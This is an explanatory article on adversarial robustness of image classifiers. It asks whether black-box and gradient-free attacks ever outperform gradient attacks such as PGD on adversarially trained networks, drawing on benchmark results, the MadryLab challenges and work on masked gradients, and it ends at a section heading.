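# Do black-box and gradient-free attacks ever beat gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks?

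## The question, and what it means for one attack to beat another

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed, within an allowed limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixels of an image, compute a score for each class (cat, truck and so on), and predict the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction more or less at will. Images made to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks trained on different images.

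Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. When Croce and Hein (2020) tested about 50 defended networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the most resistant ones all used variations of it. Trainers normally make these examples using the network's gradients, which give, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the network's error. Testers mostly evaluate the trained network with attacks that also use its gradients. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warned that a network can overfit to the attack used in training, and advised testers to try gradient-free attacks as well.

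Do black-box and gradient-free attacks ever find failures on adversarially trained networks that gradient attacks miss? Much of the disagreement about this comes from loose use of the word "beat", so this section defines it.

### What the attacker may change

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. A change $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

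The threat set $\Delta$ contains all the changes the attacker may make. It is usually a ball, meaning every change whose size is at most some radius $\varepsilon$. The two most common measures of size are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity ball lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 ball lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

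Nearly all the experiments use three collections of pictures:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe how they assembled it).
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, documents, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, 10,000 of them for testing.
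- ImageNet, in the version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, set out, has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation. Robustness tests often use only 1,000 of the validation photographs.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual L-infinity radius is 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Computers store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by up to eight levels. The usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is about 2.3 levels per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image.

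Researchers choose these radii so that no allowed change should alter a picture's true label. MNIST has a much larger radius, about 76 levels, but Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under that much noise, whereas an L-infinity change of 0.2 ruins most CIFAR-10 pictures. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture in any dataset into the same plain grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

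Norm balls are a poor model of what a real adversary would do, as Carlini and colleagues concede, but they give every attack the same well-defined set of perturbations to search. Most of the work has used the L-infinity norm. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, compared with 20 CIFAR-10 models at an L2 radius of 0.5.

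### The training objective and the PGD update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. It is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the inner part of the expression, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of those worst losses small.

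No formula gives the inner maximum, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity ball, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+\Delta}$ then brings any value that has strayed outside the threat set back to its edge. (Despite the name, PGD climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign flipped.)

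On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of two pixel levels each, within a radius of eight. The attack can move a pixel value of 100 anywhere from 92 to 108. It starts at a random point in that window, and if a step would take the value to 109, the projection returns it to 108. Seven steps cover 14 levels, nearly the full width of the window. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01.

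After the last step, the trainer updates the weights on the changed image instead of the original. Repeating this for each batch produces a PGD-trained network. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the training loss fell steadily anyway. They also conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would do much better than PGD. This conjecture matters because the network is trained on whatever PGD finds, not on the true inner maximum.

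### Robust accuracy is only ever an upper bound

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change in the threat set. An attack's success rate is the share of images on which it gets a wrong answer from the network. The two add up to 100% if images that the network misclassified before the attack count as successes, but papers differ on whether to count them.

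Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it covers every allowed change to a picture. With a radius of eight levels, each value in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, so the threat set around one picture can hold $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. An attack examines a few hundred or a few thousand points of the threat set and reports the best one. If that point fools the network, which anyone can check, the network is not robust on that image. If it doesn't, some other point might. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has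 to rule out all of them.

The accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and more effort can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one random start, and the same network kept 91.8% under 100 steps. With 20 restarts (fresh runs from new random points, keeping the attack's best result), it kept 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100 steps.

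The gap has not closed with newer models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers under PGD with 100 steps and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three of which use gradients and one of which uses only scores. One wide residual network from 2024 had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, and another from 2020 had 43.7% under PGD and 40.0% under AutoAttack. High accuracy may therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) complain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that readers cannot tell which from the accuracy alone. Some methods prove lower bounds on robust accuracy, but these tend to fall far below the true value unless the network was trained with the proof in mind.

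### What the attacker gets to see

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use, and the field has largely kept their scheme.

A white-box gradient attack such as PGD has full access to the network, including its weights, and uses it to compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit inputs but gets back the score for every class, and so can tell whether a small change helped even when the prediction stayed the same. In a decision-based attack, the attacker gets back only the predicted label, and so can't tell whether a change helped until the image crosses from one class to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network, called the surrogate, and then tries them on the target, so building them requires no answers from the target. Training a good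 surrogate usually requires data similar to the target's training data.

"Black-box" covers the last three kinds, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) divides its collection the same way. None of these attacks computes a gradient through the target, but "black-box" does not mean "gradient-free". A transfer attack typically uses the surrogate's gradients, and many score-based attacks estimate the target's gradient numerically from the returned scores.

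An attacker with less information needs more queries, where a query is one evaluation of the target on an input the attacker chooses. According to Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converges within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while it is not unusual for a black-box attack to need more than 100,000 queries.

### Why a black-box attack can never beat the best white-box attack

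An attacker who has a network's weights can run it on any input and use the scores or only the label. They can also train a surrogate, or use the target itself as one. They can therefore run every black-box attack as well as every gradient attack, so the best white-box attack does at least as well as the best black-box attack on every network and every image. This also holds for a fixed computing budget, since the attacker can use all of it on queries.

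Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both rely on this containment. It applies to attackers, but people easily mistake it for a claim about algorithms. It doesn't guarantee that PGD with 20 steps, a given step size and one random start will outdo a random search with 5,000 queries. When a paper reports that a black-box attack "beat" the white-box one, this can only mean that the black-box attack beat a particular gradient attack run with a particular effort.

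Effort includes the number of steps and restarts, the step size, the choice of loss and even the software, though headline results seldom mention these. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attack implementations by how close each came to the best result from all the tested attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% as implemented in one library and 26% in another. Anyone who had compared a new black-box attack with the second implementation would quite possibly have reported a win.

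Gradient attacks have more information about the network than black-box attacks, so they should do better. When a black-box attack wins, Carlini and colleagues treat the result as strong evidence of masked gradients, meaning gradients that do not lead to adversarial examples although such examples exist. Before accepting that diagnosis, one would want to check whether a more careful gradient attack closes the gap. A loss by the black-box attack is harder to interpret, because the attack may simply have run out of queries.

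### Ten images

Comparing two percentages can also hide a win. Suppose a network correctly classifies ten test images before any attack. Attack A uses gradients, and attack B uses only the network's output scores.

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 3 | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 4 | fooled | correct | fooled |
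| 5 | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 6 | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 7 | correct | correct | correct |
| 8 | correct | correct | correct |
| 9 | correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct | correct |
| **Robust accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

Judged by the totals, the attacks tie, and a paper that ran either one would report 60%. Yet the network has adversarial examples on six of the ten images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 40%. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then, over $n$ images,

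$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The left side takes the worst result for each image across all the attacks and then averages over images, while the right side averages each attack's results over images and then picks the strongest attack. Only the left side uses everything the attacks found, and Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to report it.

An attack can break fewer images than another and still lower the worst-case accuracy. If B had failed on images 1 and 2, it would have left 80% accuracy and looked much weaker than A, but the worst-case accuracy would still have been 40%. If B had broken only images 1 to 4, it would have matched A exactly and added nothing. We can tell from total accuracy which attack is stronger on its own, but we have to compare results image by image to tell whether a gradient-free attack finds failures that a gradient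 attack misses.

How much it matters whether attacks are scored singly or together varies a lot between networks. On one CIFAR-10 defence from 2019, Croce and Hein measured 29.73% robust accuracy under one gradient attack and 29.10% under a gradient attack of a different design. Counting an image as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks broke it lowered robust accuracy to 26.93%, which is 217 fewer of the 10,000 test images than under the second attack. On Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 44.28% under the strongest single attack and 44.04% under all four together, a difference of 24 images.

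Scionis and colleagues extend this idea with an "attack frontier", the smallest successful change to each image found by any attack in a large pool. Ensembles drawn from that pool came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did on 10 of 13 networks under the L-infinity norm, so there is some room to lower AutoAttack's figures. The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool, and a new attack that broke one more image would lower it.

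## 2017: PGD is proposed as the strongest gradient attack

Adversarial training works as intended only if PGD finds input changes close to the worst possible, and in 2017 there was good reason to doubt that it did. A network's loss has many peaks as a function of the pixels, and an algorithm that only moves uphill stops at the first one it reaches. Some earlier researchers had maximized a linear approximation of the loss instead. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD very many times to see where it stopped.

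### A hundred thousand starts on one image

Madry et al. took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image they drew 100,000 random starting points in the L-infinity ball, ran PGD from each one until the loss stopped rising, and recorded the final loss. They did this on both a normally trained network and a PGD-trained one.

For each image, the final losses of the 100,000 runs fell in a narrow range with no outliers. If there were a few high peaks among many low ones, some runs should have ended with a much higher loss than the rest. The final losses were far lower on the PGD-trained networks. The loss also rose at a similar rate across runs and levelled off after a few steps.

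The runs had found many different peaks in the loss, all of nearly the same height. Mądry and colleagues showed this by measuring the L2 distance and the angle between every pair of end points. The distances were about what one would expect between two random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90 degrees, as they are for unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dropped by a constant factor towards the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

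Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the changes were less related to that gradient at larger radii. This counts against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient at the original image.

Ten images is a small sample, and when an image is close to the boundary between two classes, a small difference in loss can decide whether the attack succeeds. 20 restarts of 100-step PGD fooled the MNIST network on about 250 more test images than a single run did, because on those images the single run had stopped at a peak in the loss that was too low.

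### The conjecture and the isolated peaks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these experiments that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They call such attackers first-order, because a gradient is the first derivative of the loss. If the conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack, so they describe PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. They didn't prove the conjecture or define "significantly".

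They also say that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss, and only suggest that first-order methods have trouble finding them. If none of 100,000 random restarts reaches a given peak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it. But a region half as wide as the ball along each of MNIST's 784 pixel values fills only $2^{-784}$ of the ball, or about $10^{-236}$. If PGD can reach a peak only from inside such a region, any feasible number of random restarts would almost certainly miss it.

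Such peaks do exist, at least on a very small network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used Reluplex, a solver that can prove that no smaller adversarial change exists, to test the claim that first-order attacks are universal. Attacks that take many gradient steps usually came close to the true minimum, and much closer than one-step attacks. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best change the gradient attack had found. On an adversarially trained network under the L-infinity norm, the true minima for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% smaller. Gradient descent could reach the better point, but only when the researchers first moved the image a small step towards it.

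Exact solvers are too slow for networks of practical size, so the smallest adversarial change can only be bounded from above and below. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed both bounds for ten MNIST images. The upper bound was the smallest adversarial change PGD could find, and the lower bound was the largest radius at which a proof ruled out any adversarial example. On normally and adversarially trained networks, the lower bound was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bound. I would guess the true minimum is nearer the PGD bound, since proof methods are known to be loose, but these results don't establish that.

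### From gradient attacks to all attacks

Mądry and colleagues also wrote that a network trained to resist PGD would be robust against "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches", and even more robust against attackers without access to its internals. They compared this kind of robustness to security in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it.

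They understandably expected attacks without gradients to be weaker, since these attacks get much less information from each query. On a CIFAR-10 image, one gradient has 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, which together show how to change all the values at once. One score query returns only the ten class scores at a single point. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take about 3,000 queries for every step of PGD.

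This argument assumes that the gradient is useful, but a gradient describes the loss only near one point. Where the loss is flat or covered in small bumps, the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, and an attack that jumps a long way and checks the new score can do better. Neither the conjecture nor the restart experiments cover such attacks. Every end point in those experiments came from gradient ascent, so the data would not include a peak that gradient ascent cannot reach.

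The comparison with cryptography has the same weakness. Cryptographers limit the attacker's computing time and allow any algorithm within that limit. Restricting attackers to first-order methods excludes some algorithms that need less computation than PGD, since a score query takes less computation than a gradient.

The extrapolation failed in one case in Mądry and colleagues' own paper. They first reported that the MNIST network, trained against L-infinity changes, also kept good accuracy under PGD with L2 changes as large as 4.5, which are big enough to confuse people. They withdrew this claim in the revised version because PGD had badly overestimated the network's L2 robustness. An attack using only the predicted label, with no gradients, showed that the network was much more brittle. The likely cause is that the network's first layer had learned to cut off pixel values below a threshold,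 which can hide the gradient. A score-based attack first tested the conjecture directly on PGD-trained networks in 2018, and random search produced evidence against it on MNIST in 2020.

### How to make a transfer attack

The black-box evidence in the 2017 paper comes from transfer attacks. They go like this:

1. The attacker collects labelled images like the ones the target was trained on. Mądry and colleagues used the same training set.
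2. The attacker trains a surrogate on them. It can be a copy of the target's design with different random initial weights, or a different design altogether.
3. For each test image, the attacker runs PGD or FGSM on the surrogate, using the surrogate's gradients. The threat set is a ball around the original image, so it is the same for both networks.
4. The attacker gives the finished images to the target and counts the mistakes.

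The attack works to the extent that networks trained on the same data have similar weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues measured this on MNIST by training the same architecture twice from different random weights and comparing the two networks' gradients at the same image. After normal training, these gradients were somewhat aligned, while gradients at two unrelated images were not aligned. After training on FGSM examples, the two networks' gradients were much less aligned.

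This table gives the main results for the PGD-trained networks, at the usual L-infinity radii.

| Target | Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | | 98.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | the target itself | 89.3% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | independently trained copy | 95.7% |
| MNIST | FGSM | the target itself | 95.6% |
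| MNIST | FGSM | a different architecture | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | normally trained copy | 85.6% |

Transfer lost clearly to the best white-box attack on both datasets. The fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is between the two seven-step attacks, which left 50.0% and 64.2%, so giving up the target's gradients cost the attacker about 14 points. Images made on a normally trained surrogate hardly worked at all and took less than two points off the clean accuracy. (Networks have improved a lot since. The CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench ranked seventh to eleventh in April 2026 had robust accuracies of 66.6% to 68.9%.)

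Transfer narrowly beat a white-box attack once in the table. On MNIST, FGSM images made on a different architecture left the target with 95.4% accuracy, while FGSM on the target itself left 95.6%. The difference is 20 images, and it shows only that FGSM is a poor way to use the target's gradients. FGSM was also the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues transferred from that architecture, as 40-step PGD on the same surrogate left 96.4%. Perhaps the extra steps fitted the images to quirks of the surrogate that the target didn't share.

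I would not read these numbers as evidence about black-box attacks in general. Mądry and colleagues presented transfer as an example of an attack that can only evaluate the target network, but a transfer attack doesn't use the target at all while creating its adversarial images. An attacker who could send the network 5,000 trial images and see the scores would have far more information, and the 2017 experiments included no such attacker. The results are also only totals, so they don't show whether transfer fooled the network on any image where white-box PGD had failed.

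### What makes a network harder to transfer to

The 2017 paper reports that adversarial examples transfer less between networks when the networks are larger or trained against stronger attacks. Its CIFAR-10 tests used a standard residual network (the "simple" one) and a version with layers ten times as wide. One copy of each was trained normally, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples. Seven-step PGD images from every network were then tested on an independently trained version of every other network.

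Transferred images did much less damage between PGD-trained networks than between normally trained ones. Between two normally trained networks, they reduced accuracy to 6.6% for the simple design and 0% for the wide one. Between two PGD-trained networks, accuracy was 57.7% for the simple design and 64.2% for the wide one. PGD-trained targets were most vulnerable to images from other PGD-trained networks. The wide PGD-trained network kept 86.0% accuracy on images from a normally trained wide surrogate, 22 points more than on images from its PGD-trained copy. An attacker transferring images to an adversarially trained network should therefore adversarially train the surrogate too.

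The evidence that capacity helps against transferred images is less convincing. With the surrogate held fixed, replacing the simple target with a wide one raised accuracy in 13 of 18 pairings. Mądry and colleagues describe the exceptions as few and close, but in one of them accuracy fell from 26.8% to zero. Much of the improvement among PGD-trained targets also comes from the wide network's higher accuracy on clean images, 87.3% against 79.4%. Images from a PGD-trained copy lowered accuracy by similar amounts on both networks, 21.7 points for the simple one and 23.1 for the wide one.

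### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack their networks. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) published the training code and architecture but kept the weights of one trained network secret. Contestants changed all 10,000 MNIST test images by up to 0.3 per pixel and emailed them to the organisers, who ran the secret network on them. The organisers published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in advance so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network.

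That limited the first phase to transfer attacks. The organisers' strongest entry reduced accuracy to 96.08%. In July 2017, Florian Tramèr lowered it to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies at once. In September, the winning entry lowered it to 92.76% using a neural network trained to generate adversarial examples. The organisers released the weights in October and opened a white-box leaderboard in November.

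Both leaderboards scored the same network, so their numbers can be compared directly. A single run of 100-step PGD left 92.52% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 93.04% with a loss that measures the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one. The best transfer attack landed between these two white-box attacks, fooling the network on 24 fewer images than the first and 28 more than the second. Fifty restarts of the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy to 89.62%, well below what the transfer attack achieved.

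MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017) followed the same format with a radius of 8/255. Its black-box leaderboard closed in December 2017 with only the organisers' four initial entries. The best of these ran PGD on a public adversarially trained copy of the network and reduced accuracy to 63.39%. After the weights were released, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and ten restarts reduced it further to 45.21%.

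The white-box leaderboards served as an informal test of the conjecture. On MNIST, the best attack submitted by August 2021 reduced accuracy to 88.00%, breaking 162 more images than PGD with 50 restarts had in 2017. On CIFAR-10, *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reduced accuracy to 44.00%, breaking 121 more images than PGD with ten restarts, by using a version of PGD that picks its starting points to spread out the network's outputs. Several years of work therefore gained between one and two percentage points, which seems to me about what I would expect if the conjecture were true. A single run of PGD was less reliable, since on MNIST it missed 452 of the images that the best attack broke.

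### When gradient ascent provably finds the worst case

Two lines of theory address when PGD can be trusted. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that, for a network with one hidden layer and random weights, PGD under a small L2 radius quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss with high probability. The result applies to a network at the start of training, not a trained one, and the number of hidden units has to grow like $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that is on the order of 17 million units. The result also guarantees only a local maximum, and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

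Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, asked when a gradient attack finds the true worst case. Write $m_t(\delta)$ for the score of a wrong class $t$ minus the score of the correct class, after a change $\delta$. The network is fooled when any $m_t$ is above zero. A common version of PGD climbs the largest of the $m_t$. Their attack, MultiTargeted, climbs each one in a separate run and keeps the best result. This loses nothing, because the order of the two maxima doesn't matter:

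$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\max_{t\neq y}\, m_t(\delta) \;=\; \max_{t\neq y}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, m_t(\delta).$$

If the network is linear throughout the threat set, then $m_t(\delta) = m_t(0) + w_t\cdot\delta$ for a fixed vector $w_t$. The largest value over an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $m_t(0) + \varepsilon\lVert w_t\rVert_1$, and gradient ascent reaches it from any starting point because the slope is the same everywhere. With ten classes, nine runs, one for each wrong class, are guaranteed to find the worst case.

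Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee, even here. The largest of several linear functions can be shaped like a V, and a run that starts on the wrong side climbs to the lower end. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one pixel and three classes in which half of all starting points lead to an end where the network is still correct, so PGD with two restarts succeeds only 75% of the time. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, PGD with two restarts fooled 96.16% of those that could be fooled, and 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable, which tends to be the case for a good classifier.

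Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear close to their test images, and MultiTargeted was stronger than ordinary PGD on the challenge network. With 180,000 gradient steps per image, it reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. Extra restarts had stopped helping ordinary PGD, which suggests that on some images almost no starting point leads to the adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues had allowed for such isolated peaks, and a different loss was enough to reach them. Whether this counts against their conjecture depends on whether "PGD" means one recipe or every attack that steps along a gradient and projects.

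The MNIST network is much less linear around its test images, so the theorem offers little help. MultiTargeted reduced the network's accuracy to 88.43%. Ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing it to 88.21%, and needed 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps. In January 2020 the Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, reached 88.25% on the same leaderboard.

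## 2017 to 2018: networks trained on one-step attacks, and the signs of masked gradients

PGD training takes a lot of compute because every step of the attack needs another gradient, so many researchers tried training on images made with a single step, as FGSM does. In 2017, adversarial images transferred from other networks fooled these networks far more often than the white-box one-step attack did, because one-step training had masked the networks' gradients.

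### Two ways to lower the training loss

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had adversarially trained Inception v3, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Their one-step attack, Step-LL, moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ towards the class that the network considers least likely. The trained network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Images made by multi-step attacks seldom fooled networks other than the one they were made on, so they concluded that the trained network should also resist black-box attackers. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the network was vulnerable to black-box attacks.

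Their explanation starts from what the trainer minimizes, which is the loss on the one-step image $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$. The attack computes that image from the network's own gradient, so the weights affect both how well the network classifies the attacked image and how strong the attack is. Training can succeed by making the network robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. It can also succeed by making the one-step attack bad at its job:

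$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low in both cases, so the trainer cannot use it to tell them apart. A network at a degenerate minimum has masked gradients, even though nobody intended to mask them.

### An example with one number

Suppose the attacker can change only one number, $d$, anywhere from -1 to 1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best wrong score, and here it is

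$$m(d) = 0.5 - d + 0.2\sin(20d).$$

The network makes an error wherever the margin $m$ is negative. The margin generally falls as $d$ rises, so the attacker should move right. But the sine term adds ripples that are only 0.2 high, yet so narrow that they dominate the slope. The gradient is $-1 + 4\cos(20d)$, which is +3 at $d=0$, so an attacker who follows it to reduce the margin moves left.

| Attack | Where it ends | Margin there |
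|---|---|---|
| One full gradient step from 0 | -1 | 1.32 |
| Many tiny gradient steps from 0 | -0.07 | 0.37 |
| One full step from 0, using the slope between -0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | -0.32 |
| Many tiny gradient steps from a random start above 0.38 | 0.56 or 0.88 | -0.26 or -0.57 |

The one-step attack ends at the edge of the allowed perturbation range that is worst for the attacker, where the network is more confident in the correct answer than it was at the starting point. An attack that takes tiny steps from the same point gets stuck at the nearest local minimum of that confidence.

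An attacker with only score queries does better by comparing two points that are far apart. The margin is about 1.11 at -0.5 and about -0.11 at 0.5, so the estimated slope is about -1.22, which has the correct sign. The query at 0.5 has already found an error, since the margin there is negative. SPSA, a score-based attack from 2018, also estimates slopes from differences in scores. A transfer attack works too. If a second network has the same overall trend without the ripples, with a margin of $0.5-d$, an attacker who follows its gradient reaches $d=1$, which fools the first network.

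But random restarts and tiny steps can fix the gradient attack. About 31% of random starting points lie above 0.38, and tiny gradient steps from any of them reach an error, so ten random restarts would all fail only about one time in 40. The ripples defeat an attack that takes one gradient at an unlucky point. A black-box attack easily beats that attack, but this doesn't mean it beats gradient attacks in general.

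### Transferred images on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues took the adversarially trained Inception v3 and trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet test images with Step-LL at a radius of 16/256, about four times the usual one. They computed each attack on one network and tested it on all the others. The table gives the error rates of the two adversarially trained networks, including images they misclassify without an attack. The first row uses the full test set.

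| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| White-box, one step | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One-step images from the best single surrogate | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Strongest of a set of 20 transfer attacks | 40.8% | 34.5% |
| White-box, two gradient steps | 58.3% | 41.6% |
| White-box, one random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% | 37.5% |

On an adversarially trained Inception v3, one-step images made from an undefended network caused about 970 more errors than one-step images made from the target itself. An undefended Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% under the same white-box attack, so anyone who ran only that attack would have credited adversarial training with a huge gain in robustness.

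The last two rows reverse the result. The random-step attack first moves every pixel value by half the radius in a random direction, then computes one gradient there and uses up the rest of the radius. It needs no more gradients than Step-LL, but it caused far more errors on Inception v3 than any transfer attack. It even beat two gradient steps on that network, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

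Other measurements support this diagnosis. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an undefended Inception v3, but only 7% after adversarial training. The average size of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, while their agreement with the direction of a multi-step attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adversarial images made on the adversarially trained networks were also weak against undefended networks, as expected if training had spoiled the attack itself.

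Tramèr and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST and got a more extreme result. One small network, trained on FGSM images, had 3.7% error under white-box FGSM, 17.1% under FGSM with a random first step, and 29.3% under FGSM images made on a different architecture, so the transfer attack beat both white-box attacks. It would probably not have beaten PGD, because another MNIST network they trained on the randomized attack kept more than 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

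One MNIST architecture was an exception, with white-box FGSM causing 11.6% error and the best transferred images only 8.9%. This network randomly dropped some of its input pixels during training, and Tramèr and colleagues think this varied the attack images enough to prevent masked gradients. The same architecture had the usual masked gradients when trained without dropping pixels.

### Training on other networks' images

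If the problem is that the network influences its own attack, some of the attack images can be made on other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues switched from batch to batch between images made on the network in training and images made on other networks. The other networks' weights stayed fixed, so training could not weaken the attacks made on them.

Ensemble adversarial training lowered the error of Inception ResNet v2 under the strongest transfer attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. The network also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. Its gradients also improved, and two gradient steps again beat the random-step attack on the ensemble-trained networks.

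The networks were still not robust to white-box attacks. Two-step and random-step attacks caused about as many errors as before. So restoring useful gradients does not by itself make a network robust, and an attacker who has its weights can still easily break a network that resists transferred images.

### Five signs

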